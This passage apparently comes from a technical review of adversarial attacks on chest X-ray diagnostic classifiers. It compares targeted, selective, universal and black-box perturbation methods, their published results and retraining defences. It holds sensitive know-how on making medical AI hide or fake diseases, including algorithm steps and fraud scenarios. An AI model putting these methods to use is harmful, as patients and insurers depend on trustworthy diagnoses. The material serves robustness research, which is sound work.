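| Erase all true findings | effusion, cardiomegaly | none |
| Hide the effusion only | effusion | the other thirteen |
| Add a hernia | hernia | the other thirteen |
| Impose "mass and hernia" | effusion, cardiomegaly, mass, hernia | the other ten |

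Targeting "no finding" is a special case of imposing a full set of labels. It is stricter than erasing only the true findings, which doesn't constrain the other twelve labels.

Papers do not use "targeted" and "untargeted" consistently. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* calls its attack on fifteen diseases untargeted, although the attack succeeds only if the classifier misses every disease present. In Song and colleagues' terms, that is a targeted attack with an empty set *B*.

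### Losses for a chosen set of labels

Multi-label classifiers usually train on binary cross-entropy, which adds up one term per label. For a set of labels *S* and desired values $t_c$ (1 for present, 0 for absent), the loss is

$$L_S(x,t) = -\sum_{c\in S}\Big[t_c\log p_c(x) + (1-t_c)\log\big(1-p_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

An attacker who wants any error raises this loss for the true labels *y*. For every other goal, the attacker lowers it for the labels they want:

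$$\begin{aligned}
\text{change any label:}\quad & \max\; L_{\text{all}}(x', y)\\
\text{erase all true findings:}\quad & \min\; L_{\text{true findings}}(x', 0)\\
\text{hide one, add one or impose a set:}\quad & \min\; L_{A\cup B}(x', t)
\end{aligned}$$

To hide an effusion, the attacker sets the target labels *t* to a copy of the true labels with effusion changed to 0. Adding a hernia means changing hernia to 1 in the copy instead, and imposing a full set of labels means using that set as *t*. PGD can minimise or maximise the loss on any of these targets within a perturbation budget.

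*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) compares attacks with and without a term that keeps the other labels unchanged. Both kinds flip the chosen labels by raising the loss for their old values instead of lowering it for their new ones. For a single label, these two methods push in the same direction, but they weight several labels differently. The derivative of the loss with respect to a label's logit is $p_c - t_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $t_c$ is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Suppose the classifier gives effusion a probability of 0.95. If the attacker raises the loss for "present", effusion has a weight of only 0.05 in the gradient, and its weight grows as the probability falls. If the attacker lowers the loss for "absent", the weight starts at 0.95 and shrinks as the probability falls.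 An attack that raises the loss for the true labels therefore gives the most weight to labels that are already wrong, and may fail to remove a confidently detected disease from the prediction.

Song and colleagues' alternative is to adapt the Carlini–Wagner attack so that each label has its own margin. Written with logits, the attacker solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda\sum_{c\in A\cup B}\max\big(0,\; -s_c\,(z_c(x+\delta)-\tau_c)\big)$$

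where $s_c$ is +1 if the attacker wants disease *c* reported and −1 if not, $\tau_c$ is the logit at the disease's cut-off, and λ sets the balance between a small perturbation and correct labels. A label adds nothing to the sum once it is on the desired side of its cut-off, so the search works only on the labels that are still wrong for the attacker. To change any label at all, the attacker can set every $s_c$ to the opposite of the true label and keep only the smallest term of the sum, which belongs to the label closest to its cut-off.

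Whether an attack changes a diagnosis depends on the cut-off for that disease, and multi-label classifiers often use a different cut-off for each disease. Lowering a score from 0.45 to 0.30 hides the disease if the cut-off is 0.4, but if the cut-off is 0.5, the classifier had already missed it.

### Which goals has an attack met?

Suppose a classifier uses a cut-off of 0.5 for every disease and labels the example X-ray correctly. The table gives its scores before and after three hypothetical attacks. The ten diseases not listed stay below the cut-off throughout.

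| | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Atelectasis | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Hernia | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Any label changed? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| All true findings erased? | – | yes | no | no |
| Only the effusion hidden? | – | no | yes | no |
| Only a hernia added? | – | no | no | yes |
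| "No finding" imposed? | – | no | no | no |

All three attacks have an untargeted success rate of 100% on this image, but no two of them met the same targeted goal. Attack A removed both diseases from the classifier's output but added atelectasis, so an insurer using it to get a clean report would have failed.

Accuracy averaged over labels hides these differences. After Attack B, 13 of the 14 labels are right, so accuracy is 93%, even though the attacker got the intended result. Averages can also make an attack look more selective than it is. If an attack changes only 1% of the labels it should preserve, and each image has 13 such labels, up to 13% of images could have at least one unwanted change. A targeted success rate should count an image only if every label in *A* changed and every label in *B* stayed the same.

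### Why it is hard to change one finding alone

Effusion and cardiomegaly often occur together, for example in heart failure, and a network computes both scores from the same internal features. A perturbation that lowers one score may therefore lower the other too. Mahmood and Elhamifar show the same problem on a photograph of a person with a bicycle. Beyond a certain perturbation budget, an attack meant to remove the label "bicycle" also changed the label "person".

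A linear classifier shows how much harder this makes the attack. The logits are 3.0 for effusion and 1.5 for cardiomegaly, which correspond to the clean scores of 0.95 and 0.82. The cut-off is a logit of 0. At each pixel, the weights for the two diseases have the same absolute value, and these absolute values add up to 100 for each disease. The two weights have the same sign on pixels that account for 80 of that 100, so any change there moves both scores in the same direction. On the remaining pixels, the weights have opposite signs.

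To hide the effusion, the attacker needs a budget of 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 grey levels. If every pixel moves by this much in the direction that lowers effusion, cardiomegaly falls by (80 − 20) × 0.03 = 1.8, from 1.5 to −0.3, and is hidden too. Hiding only the effusion takes a larger budget, because the attacker has to move the pixels where the signs agree by less than the full budget to keep cardiomegaly from falling below its cut-off. The smallest budget that works is 0.0375, or about 10 grey levels, with the opposite-sign pixels moved by the full budget and the others by three-quarters of it.

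The budget an attacker needs depends on which disease they want to hide. Cardiomegaly reaches its cut-off at a budget of only 0.015, when the effusion logit is still at least 2.1, so hiding cardiomegaly alone needs no extra budget. If the signs agreed on every pixel, the gap of 1.5 between the two logits would never change, and no budget would hide the effusion while leaving cardiomegaly in place.

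In a deep network, the relationships between outputs change as the image changes. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, note that raising or lowering one output may alter the others unpredictably. Their attack uses the gradients of all the outputs to find the combination of output changes that reaches the desired labels with the smallest perturbation. If the network's curvature makes the attack miss those labels, it repeats the calculation.

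### Selective attacks on everyday photographs

Most tests of selective attacks use photographs. Song and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network that recognises twenty kinds of object. For each of 1,000 photographs from the VOC 2007 collection, they chose one label to remove and one to add, and required the other eighteen to stay the same. The margin attack left 5% of the chosen labels unchanged and changed 0.4% of the others, with a root-mean-square pixel change of about 2.4 grey levels. A single-step attack like FGSM left 90% of the chosen labels unchanged, and a multi-label version of DeepFool left 71% unchanged despite much larger perturbations.

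Changing all twenty labels at once was less reliable. The margin attack left 55% of the labels unchanged on VOC 2007 but only 5% on the similar collection VOC 2012. Even 5% averages one label per image, so many images still missed the full target. Tondi and colleagues report that their attack can change up to ten of twenty labels as desired, which they say earlier methods could not do.

Song and colleagues also designed attacks that change the order of the scores, for systems that rank labels instead of applying a cut-off. In one test, the aim was to remove "person" and keep every other label. One ranking attack left "person" above the cut-off on 98 of 100 images, because it only had to move "person" below the other objects in the photograph, which was possible while its score was still high. A stricter version also had to rank "person" below every absent object. It removed the label from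 all 100 images, but its perturbations were more than three times as large as those of the margin attack, which succeeded on 93. A ranking measure such as AUROC can likewise change greatly while the yes-or-no answers stay the same.

These results may not carry over to X-rays. Objects in a photograph often occupy separate areas, but on a chest X-ray an effusion can hide the edge of the heart, which a reader would use to judge the heart's size.

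### Reversing six labels on CheXpert

Rao and colleagues attacked classifiers with six outputs: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema (fluid in the lung), pleural effusion and "no finding". They counted CheXpert's uncertain labels as positive for atelectasis and edema and negative for the rest. Their untargeted attacks raised the binary cross-entropy for the true labels. The table gives AUROC after PGD, averaged over the six outputs. Each column is a classifier under attack, and each row is the network used to build the adversarial examples.

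| Examples built on | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.827 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.027 | 0.280 | 0.335 | 0.452 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.161 | 0.041 | 0.355 | 0.403 |
| VGG16 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.375 |
| Inception v3 | 0.547 | 0.511 | 0.567 | 0.045 |
| The other three networks combined | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.356 | 0.351 |

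When the attacker had the classifier's weights (a white-box attack), PGD almost completely reversed the ranking of positive and negative images. On DenseNet-121, AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.027. FGSM, which takes only one step, left white-box AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34.

How well attacks transferred depended heavily on which network they were built on and which they targeted. VGG16 was the best single substitute for attacks on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Examples built on Inception v3 left the other classifiers slightly above chance, and Inception v3 was also the hardest to attack with examples built on other networks. One possible reason is that Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and the others take 224, so resizing may blur the perturbation. Another is architecture, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

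Combining three substitutes worked better than using the best single one against three of the four classifiers, but the gains were small with ordinary PGD. The diverse-input attack benefited more. It lowered Inception v3's AUROC to 0.21 with three substitutes and to 0.36 with the best single one. Rao and colleagues also tried the distributionally adversarial attack, which adds information from the other images in a batch to each image's gradient. It made Inception v3 a better substitute, lowering AUROC on the other three classifiers to between 0.37 and 0.46.

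All these results use the very large budget of 0.3, probably on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, since the paper's defence tests use 4/255. In a separate white-box test with 40 steps, most of the fall in AUROC came at budgets below 0.1, and for PGD, AUROC began to rise again at about 0.3. The search more likely failed to find the best perturbation within the larger budget, though Rao and colleagues conclude that oversized perturbations weaken an attack.

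An untargeted attack pushes all six labels away from their true values. On an X-ray with edema and effusion, a fully successful attack would make the classifier report "no finding" together with atelectasis, cardiomegaly and consolidation. Simple software could reject that output because it contradicts itself. Mahmood and Elhamifar propose such a check for photographs, using a graph of related labels in which "bicycle" cannot appear without "wheeled vehicle". They also built an attack that keeps the output consistent by changing the related labels too. An attacker who wanted a credible "no finding" from Rao and colleagues' classifiers would likewise have to make the other labels consistent with it.

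### Did targeted attacks fail on CheXpert?

Rao and colleagues also tried targeted attacks on the multi-label task and report that they performed poorly. They suggest that the methods are either too weak for targeted attacks or unsuited to classifiers that give several answers, since they had been tested on classifiers that give one. They give no figures for these attacks and do not describe the targets, so it is unclear whether the attacks failed to hide one disease, to impose a whole set of labels or to do something else.

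The second explanation cannot cover every method they tried, because the methods they cite include Song and colleagues' attack, which was designed for multi-label classifiers. The failure is also hard to reconcile with the untargeted results. Reversing all six labels amounts to reaching a full chosen set, the opposite of the truth, and PGD came close to that in the rankings. One possible reason for the difference is that a ranking can reverse without every score crossing its cut-off. Another is that the opposite of the truth may be an easier target than a set in which some labels must stay the same.

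### A chosen set of labels on CheXNet

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used PGD to make CheXNet report two diseases they had chosen, hernia and mass, on a chest X-ray that it had labeled with three others.

| Disease | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 95.02% | 0.02% |
| Cardiomegaly | 97.16% | 0.52% |
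| Atelectasis | 72.56% | 2.29% |
| Hernia | a label not given before the attack | 92.33% |
| Mass | a label not given before the attack | 97.51% |

All five labels changed by wide margins, which shows that Rao and colleagues' failure is not a general rule. The paper does not give scores for the other nine diseases, so the attack may have altered some of those too. It also gives no success rate for targeted attacks across the test set, so it is unclear how often an attacker could repeat this result. The example does not test the harder selective goals, such as hiding the effusion while keeping the cardiomegaly, because the attack removed every disease the classifier had found.

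The results measured over many images come from untargeted attacks. Besides PGD, Xu and colleagues used generative adversarial perturbations (GAP), in which a second neural network learns to produce a perturbation for any X-ray in a single pass. The GAP perturbation budgets of 7 and 11 are presumably in grey levels. The GAP results below are for validation images.

| Attack on CheXNet | Accuracy | AUROC | Fooling rate |
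|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 0.807 | – |
| PGD, budget 2/255, 1 step | 64.1% | 0.562 | 23.6% |
| PGD, budget 4/255, 4 steps | 45.5% | 0.308 | 43.2% |
| GAP, budget 7 | 58.0% | 0.736 | 33.1% |
| GAP, budget 11 | 39.5% | 0.748 | 51.4% |

At the larger budgets, GAP lowered accuracy further than PGD but left AUROC close to its clean value. GAP probably pushed each disease's score in the same direction on most X-rays, which changes many predictions but not how the images rank by score.

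Xu and colleagues also counted how often pairs of diseases appeared together in CheXNet's predictions on 22,433 test images. After PGD, the labels were more closely linked, including pairs that had no link on clean images. "Infiltration" appeared 38,000 times before the attack and 210,000 times after. Both totals exceed the number of images, so they probably count pairings with other labels. If so, the attack made the classifier report infiltration alongside many other diseases on a typical X-ray.

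An untargeted attack mostly adds diseases, because its loss pushes every label away from the truth and most of the fourteen diseases are absent from any given X-ray. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) treats a long list of labels as the goal of an attack. Such a list would be of little use for fraud, since a radiologist would be suspicious of a patient with ten chest diseases.

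### Targets chosen by clinical risk

Ghamizi and colleagues designed a targeted attack that pushes each X-ray towards diseases that rarely accompany its highest-scoring one. Instead of picking the targets by hand, they counted how often each pair of diseases occurs together in ChestX-ray14. Infiltration often occurs with atelectasis, for example, but rarely with pneumothorax. The attack's target is a list of values, one per disease, with higher values for rarer pairings. They reason that doctors can recover more easily from confusing two related diseases than two unrelated ones.

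To measure success, the researchers multiply each disease's score after the attack by its target value, add up the products, and call the sum RISK. It was lowest for the model trained on ChestX-ray14 (0.17 to 0.18, depending on the loss function) and highest for the one trained on PadChest (0.27 to 0.28). RISK rises if an attack increases every score, even if the scores for the chosen diseases rise no more than the others, so it is not a targeted success rate. The results also include no RISK values for clean images as a baseline.

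### Are multi-label classifiers harder to attack?

Xu and colleagues describe the multi-label classifier as harder to attack than a single-label one, and Rao and colleagues also call multi-label attacks more challenging. Ghamizi and colleagues, however, say that multi-label classifiers are much easier to attack because the boundaries between their answers are more blended.

Extra labels can make an attack easier or harder, depending on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker needs to change only one label, so each extra label adds a way to succeed, and the smallest perturbation that works shrinks or stays the same. If the attacker must control the whole list, the smallest perturbation that works grows or stays the same, because each extra label is one more condition to meet.

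The way researchers count errors adds to the disagreement. With the same PGD settings, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' two-class skin-cancer classifier fell to 0%, while CheXNet's fell from 86.5% to 45.5%. Their paper defines accuracy by image, but 86.5% would be remarkably high if all fourteen labels had to be right, so CheXNet's figures are probably averages over labels. If so, the attack left the average X-ray with between seven and eight wrong labels. If an X-ray counted as correct only when every label was right, CheXNet's accuracy might also have been close to zero.

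## Can one perturbation fool a classifier on most images?

If the attacker has the classifier's weights, one faint pattern added to every chest X-ray can make more than 90% of the images come out with the same chosen answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced such patterns for everyday photographs. They looked for a single perturbation ρ that meets two conditions:

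$$\lVert \rho \rVert_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(C(x+\rho) \neq C(x)\big) \ge R$$

Here *R* is the fooling rate the attacker wants across all images of the kind the classifier sees. An attack on a single image requires a new search for each X-ray, but with a universal perturbation the attacker searches once and adds the same pattern to every image.

### How the algorithm works

The chest X-ray studies described here come from one group at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan. For untargeted attacks, the group adapted the 2017 algorithm by replacing DeepFool with FGSM, which is faster and can also aim at a chosen class. The targeted version comes from Hirano and Takemoto (2020), in *Simple Iterative Method for Generating Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Both versions follow the same steps:

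1. Start with no perturbation, so ρ = 0.
2. Pick a training image *x* at random and add the current perturbation. If the attack already succeeds on this image, move on to another.
3. If it does not, compute one small FGSM step *s* from the perturbed image.
4. Add the step and classify the image again. Keep the step only if the attack now succeeds.
5. Project the new perturbation back into the budget and pick the next image.

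The two versions differ in what counts as success:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & \text{compute } s \text{ if } C(x+\rho)=C(x), \quad \text{keep it if } C(x+\rho+s)\neq C(x)\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & \text{compute } s \text{ if } C(x+\rho)\neq t, \quad \text{keep it if } C(x+\rho+s)=t
\end{aligned}$$

*Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* used a step size of 0.001 and 15 iterations, presumably passes through all 13,569 training images. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each step changed a pixel by about a quarter of a grey level. Such a small step changes the classifier's answer only if the image is already close to a decision boundary, so the first steps come from images like these. As the perturbation grows, it brings other images close to a boundary, and they then add steps too.

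The algorithm tests each step only on the image that produced it. A step that works on one X-ray may undo the attack on another, so the algorithm has to go through the same images several times.

An attacker would not need to implement the untargeted or the targeted attack, because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, includes both.

### The budget as a percentage

The group sets each perturbation budget as a percentage of the average image norm. An image's L-infinity norm is the value of its brightest pixel, which averages 237 in COVIDx, so a 2% budget lets each pixel change by up to 4.7 grey levels and a 1% budget by up to 2.4.

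In the group's two-class pneumonia study, a 4% budget under the L2 norm lets the attacker change each pixel by about 5.5 grey levels if the change is spread evenly over a 299 × 299 greyscale image. A 2% budget allows about 2.7.

### Three classes: the COVID-Net study

The COVID-19 study attacked two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Without an attack, the small version classified 92.6% of the test images correctly and the large version 94.4%. Both networks classify ordinary X-rays, so the results don't show how CT classifiers would perform, although the study's abstract mentions "computed tomography".

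The table shows results on the test images for perturbations limited by the L-infinity norm. The first row gives fooling rates and the others give targeted success rates. The rates in brackets are for random noise of the same size.

| Attack | Small, 1% | Small, 2% | Large, 1% | Large, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 64.9% (1.3%) | 87.4% (13.4%) | 77.1% (3.5%) | 85.7% (19.9%) |
| Target "normal" | 64.9% (45.9%) | 96.1% (39.4%) | 56.7% (44.2%) | 93.9% (35.9%) |
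| Target "pneumonia" | 61.9% (41.6%) | 98.3% (37.7%) | 53.2% (40.3%) | 98.3% (33.8%) |
| Target "COVID-19" | 84.0% (12.6%) | 100% (22.9%) | 92.2% (15.6%) | 100% (30.3%) |

With a 2% budget under the L2 norm, the untargeted rates were the same and the targeted rates were between 97.8% and 100%.

Because COVID-Net has three classes, these results show that an attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. The lowest targeted rate at 2% was 93.9%, for "normal", which means that the perturbation moved at least about 89% of the other images into that class.

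The untargeted fooling rates stop at about 87%, below the targeted rates, only because some images were in the COVID-19 class from the start. The untargeted perturbations at 2% made both networks label almost every image COVID-19. If they had labeled every image COVID-19, the fooling rate would have been 86.6%, or 200 of the 231 test images. The published rates are 85.7% and 87.4%, or 198 and 202 images. The untargeted attack therefore controlled the output about as completely as the targeted ones did.

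The count of 202 images is also two higher than a complete collapse could produce if the study had counted errors against the true labels, as its definition says. This suggests, as does the 0.4% rate for weak random noise, that the study instead compared the network's answers before and after the attack. In that case, a complete collapse would give 202 images if the small network had labeled 29 clean images COVID-19. The network gave 28 or 29 images that label under weak noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

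The fooling rates were higher on the training images, at 98.5% for the small network and 97.4% for the large one. The mix of classes explains this better than the study's own explanation, which is that the perturbations were built on those images. COVID-19 accounts for 1.1% of the training images and 13.4% of the test images, so a perturbation that made the network label every image COVID-19 would have a fooling rate of 98.9% on the training set and 86.6% on the test set.

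The study suggests two reasons why the answers drift towards COVID-19. First, COVID-19 is rare in the training data, so labelling every image as COVID-19 fools the classifier on the most images. Labelling every training image "pneumonia" would have fooled it on only 59.8% of them, and "normal" on only 41.3%. Second, COVID-Net's developers gave COVID-19 images extra weight during training, which may have made that answer more sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

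The results for random noise support the idea that the network itself is sensitive. The large network labeled 15.6% of images COVID-19 with 1% noise and 30.3% with 2% noise. Random noise involves no search for the highest fooling rate, so the rarity of COVID-19 in that search cannot explain the rise.

**Hiding COVID-19 takes a larger perturbation than faking it.** On the small network, a 1% perturbation (2.4 grey levels) aimed at "COVID-19" moved about 80% of the normal and pneumonia images into that class. At the same size, the perturbation aimed at "normal" moved about half of the pneumonia images, and the one aimed at "pneumonia" moved about half of the normal images, but almost no COVID-19 images moved in either case. At 2% (4.7 grey levels), almost all COVID-19 images moved to whichever class the attacker had chosen.

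**A targeted perturbation can change more answers than an untargeted one.** With a budget of 1%, the perturbation aimed at "COVID-19" led the small network to assign 194 test images to that class. If 29 of them were already classified that way, the attack changed at least 165 answers, compared with 150 for the untargeted perturbation with the same budget. Under the L2 norm, the targeted perturbation changed at least 142 answers and the untargeted one 134. One likely reason is that untargeted steps from different images push towards different wrong classes and partly cancel out, while targeted steps all push towards the same class. Researchers who test only untargeted universal perturbations may therefore underestimate how many answers a single perturbation can change.

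The study also compares COVID-Net with networks trained on photographs, for which universal perturbations needed budgets of 5% or more to succeed on over 80% of images. It suggests that COVID-Net is more vulnerable because X-rays look so alike that many lie close to a decision boundary. That may be right, but the networks also differed in design and number of classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the X-rays.

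### Two classes: seven networks

Hirano and colleagues trained seven networks to distinguish pneumonia from normal X-rays, using 900 training images per class. The networks averaged 98.4% accuracy on clean test images. The table gives the results for perturbations limited by the L2 norm, with results for random noise in brackets. The limit was twice as large for untargeted perturbations as for targeted ones.

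| Network | Untargeted, 4% | Target "normal", 2% | Target "pneumonia", 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 81.7% (2.4%) | 96.1% (52.8%) | 93.3% (47.2%) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 78.0% (2.6%) | 98.3% (53.1%) | 93.9% (46.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | 72.6% (7.2%) | 95.7% (53.5%) | 95.2% (46.5%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 69.8% (3.9%) | 94.8% (51.9%) | 92.0% (48.1%) |
| DenseNet-169 | 67.6% (2.8%) | 95.7% (52.0%) | 93.1% (48.0%) |
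| VGG16 | 49.8% (2.2%) | 95.6% (50.2%) | 95.0% (49.8%) |
| VGG19 | 49.3% (3.9%) | 97.6% (51.7%) | 95.2% (48.3%) |

VGG16 looks much more robust than Inception v3 in the untargeted column, but the targeted columns show almost no difference between them. A linear classifier helps to explain this. Suppose it answers "pneumonia" when the score $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero. With a universal perturbation, the score becomes

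$$w\cdot(x+\rho) + b = (w\cdot x + b) + w\cdot\rho$$

The added term $w\cdot\rho$ is the same for every image. If it is positive, it can change a prediction from "normal" to "pneumonia" but never the reverse. Half of the test images are normal, so even a perfect attack on an accurate linear classifier has a fooling rate of about 50%.

VGG16's 49.8% is therefore close to what complete control would produce. The perturbation aimed at "pneumonia" confirms that the network is easy to control. With half the budget, it raised the share of images classified as pneumonia from about 50% to 95.0%, so it flipped about nine in ten of the normal images.

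The untargeted perturbations against the other five networks had fooling rates well above 50%, so they must have caused errors in both directions. Inception v3 labeled most normal images as pneumonia and most pneumonia images as normal. The same pattern can raise one image's score and lower another's because the network is not linear.

Hirano and colleagues describe VGG16 and VGG19 as relatively robust, and link this to earlier findings that shallower networks resist attacks better. The X-ray results do not support that claim, but their results on skin photographs give it some support. A 2% perturbation aimed at "melanoma" succeeded on only 40.4% of images with VGG16, compared with at least 90% on the five networks outside the VGG family. However, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) reports a 97.6% success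 rate for the same network and target at 4%, so doubling the perturbation size removed the advantage.

### Universal perturbations rarely transferred

Hirano and colleagues also tested perturbations built on Inception v3 against the other architectures. On chest X-rays, the untargeted perturbation changed only about 10% of predictions on average. The targeted ones left the share of images classified as the target class at its baseline of about 50%.

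Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations did transfer between networks trained on photographs. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the medical tasks have few classes and X-rays lack colour. Their results on skin photographs fit this idea. Those images are in colour and have seven classes, and the fooling rate after transfer was about 45%.

All of these tests paired networks with different architectures. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks on single X-rays transferred best between networks with the same architecture, so a universal perturbation might also transfer better to a close copy of the network it was built on.

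### Does retraining help?

The group tried adversarial retraining as a defence in both of its white-box studies. It built ten universal perturbations against a network, added them to half of the training images and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training data). It then measured the success of a new perturbation built against the retrained network. The group repeated this procedure five times. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

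| Network | Attack | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net, small | Untargeted, 2% | 87.4% | 22.1% |
| COVID-Net, small | Target "COVID-19", 1% | 84.0% | 16.5% |
| Inception v3, pneumonia | Untargeted, 4% | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Inception v3, pneumonia | Target "pneumonia", 2% | about 95% | about 50% |

On COVID-Net, retraining prevented the collapse into one class. Under the new untargeted perturbation, the network classified almost all normal and COVID-19 images correctly but still misclassified 45% of the pneumonia images. The targeted rate of 16.5% is only slightly above the roughly 13% of images that the network labeled COVID-19 without an attack.

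The fall in the fooling rate from 81.7% to 46.7% on Inception v3 is much less reassuring. Before retraining, the untargeted perturbation made the network mislabel both normal and pneumonia images. After retraining, it made the network label most images normal, and assigning most images to one class cannot produce a fooling rate much above 50%. The network still missed most cases of pneumonia under attack, so the lower rate would not have protected those patients.

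Hirano and colleagues found that retraining worked well against targeted perturbations but had a limited effect on untargeted ones. The comparison is unfair because, in both studies, the targeted perturbations had only half the budget of the untargeted ones. The researchers also retrained each network on perturbations aimed at one disease class, then attacked it with new perturbations aimed at the same class. They did not test whether these networks would also resist a perturbation aimed at "normal", which is what someone hiding a disease would use.

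### Perturbations built from everyday photographs

Minagi and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a universal perturbation from everyday photographs instead of X-rays, which hospitals rarely release. They ran the same algorithm on 100,000 ImageNet images, converted to grey, and added the resulting pattern to chest X-rays. The attacker still needs the classifier's weights.

The method works partly because developers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuning changes it little. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang et al., 2020) offers another reason. It found that when an image carries a universal perturbation, the perturbation's features dominate the network's output and the image itself acts like noise. If so, the attacker's choice of images for building the perturbation should matter little, and Zhang and colleagues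 successfully built targeted perturbations from unrelated images.

The next table shows targeted success rates on chest X-rays with a 4% budget.

| Target | Source of the perturbation | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | X-rays | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Normal | ImageNet photographs | 97.6% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Normal | Random noise | 55.7% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Pneumonia | X-rays | 97.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
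| Pneumonia | ImageNet photographs | 60.0% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| Pneumonia | Random noise | 45.0% | 46.1% | 44.1% |

Perturbations made from photographs worked almost as well as those made from X-rays when the target was "normal", but much less well when it was "pneumonia". The 60.0% success rate on Inception v3, against a baseline of about 50%, could mean that the attack converted as few as one in five normal images. Results were similar with photographs from Open Images, which the networks had not been pretrained on.

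Minagi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks classify photographs. The networks labeled about 80% of the photographs "pneumonia", so an attack aimed at that class had already succeeded on most of them and the algorithm rarely updated the perturbation. The untargeted attack could fool the most photographs by pushing them towards "normal", and on X-rays it then made all three networks label most images normal, with a fooling rate of about 50%. Minagi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might avoid these problems by choosing a more balanced set of photographs, but they did not try it.

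Minagi and colleagues found that an Inception v3 trained from random weights was less vulnerable than the pretrained version and classified about as many clean X-rays correctly (97.8%). At a budget of 8%, its fooling rate was 22.2% for an untargeted perturbation built from photographs and 45.9% for one built from X-rays. The pretrained version's rates were about 50% and 80% at half that budget. However, the network trained from random weights may have been assigning nearly every image to one class when its fooling rate was 45.9%, so that rate does not show that it resists perturbations built from X-rays.

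### Perturbations built from queries alone

An attacker without the weights can still build a universal perturbation if the classifier returns its probabilities. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, do this by trial and error. Their algorithm picks a random wave-like pattern, adds a little of it to the current perturbation and projects the result back into the budget. It then submits a whole set of images *X* with the new perturbation ρ′ and keeps the change if

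$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & \sum_{x\in X} p_{C(x)}(x+\rho') < \sum_{x\in X} p_{C(x)}(x+\rho)\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & \sum_{x\in X} p_t(x+\rho') > \sum_{x\in X} p_t(x+\rho)
\end{aligned}$$

The algorithm accepts an untargeted change only if it lowers the total probability of the original predictions, and a targeted change only if it raises the total probability of the chosen class. If adding the pattern does not help, the algorithm tries subtracting it. Unlike the gradient-based algorithm, it evaluates every change on all the images at once, so it never accepts a change that strengthens the attack on one image but weakens it more on the rest.

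The patterns are the broadest waves of the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different widths. Koga and Takemoto used only the lowest 28 of 299 frequencies. If that limit applies both across and down the image, the algorithm chooses from 784 patterns instead of adjusting about 89,000 pixels one by one.

For chest X-rays, Koga and Takemoto used 200 test images and up to 5,000 steps. Each step takes 200 or 400 queries, so a full run takes between one and two million. They argue that this matters little because the attacker makes these queries only once and can then reuse the perturbation on any image. A hospital that limited or monitored queries could still slow such an attack or make it easy to notice.

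They limited the perturbations to 4% under the L2 norm for both kinds of attack and tested them on the remaining 340 X-rays. The figures in brackets are again for random noise.

| Network | Untargeted | Target "normal" | Target "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 41.8% (2.1%) | 67.1% (54.4%) | 91.8% (45.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% (5.9%) | 53.8% (57.6%) | 97.6% (42.4%) |
| VGG16 | 50.0% (1.8%) | 97.4% (51.5%) | 97.1% (48.5%) |

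The untargeted perturbations made all three networks label most images as pneumonia, so they had almost the same effect as the perturbations aimed at that class. On Inception v3, the fooling rate of 41.8% and the targeted success rate of 91.8% describe nearly the same result, because the 50-point difference is about the share of images that were in the pneumonia class before the attack.

A clinic that wanted false positives could therefore have used this method against any of the three networks. Someone who wanted to hide pneumonia would have succeeded only against VGG16, one of the two networks that Hirano and colleagues call relatively robust. On ResNet-50, the perturbation aimed at "normal" did no better than random noise. Perturbations built from photographs, by contrast, worked better for hiding pneumonia than for faking it.

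Koga and Takemoto attribute the failures to the limited information that queries provide, and possibly to imbalanced data. Imbalance cannot be the reason on chest X-rays, because they used 100 images from each class. Limited information cannot be the whole reason, because the same kind of query was enough to push almost every image towards "pneumonia". The networks may be easier to push in that direction with broad wave patterns. Koga and Takemoto suggest trying other types of pattern.

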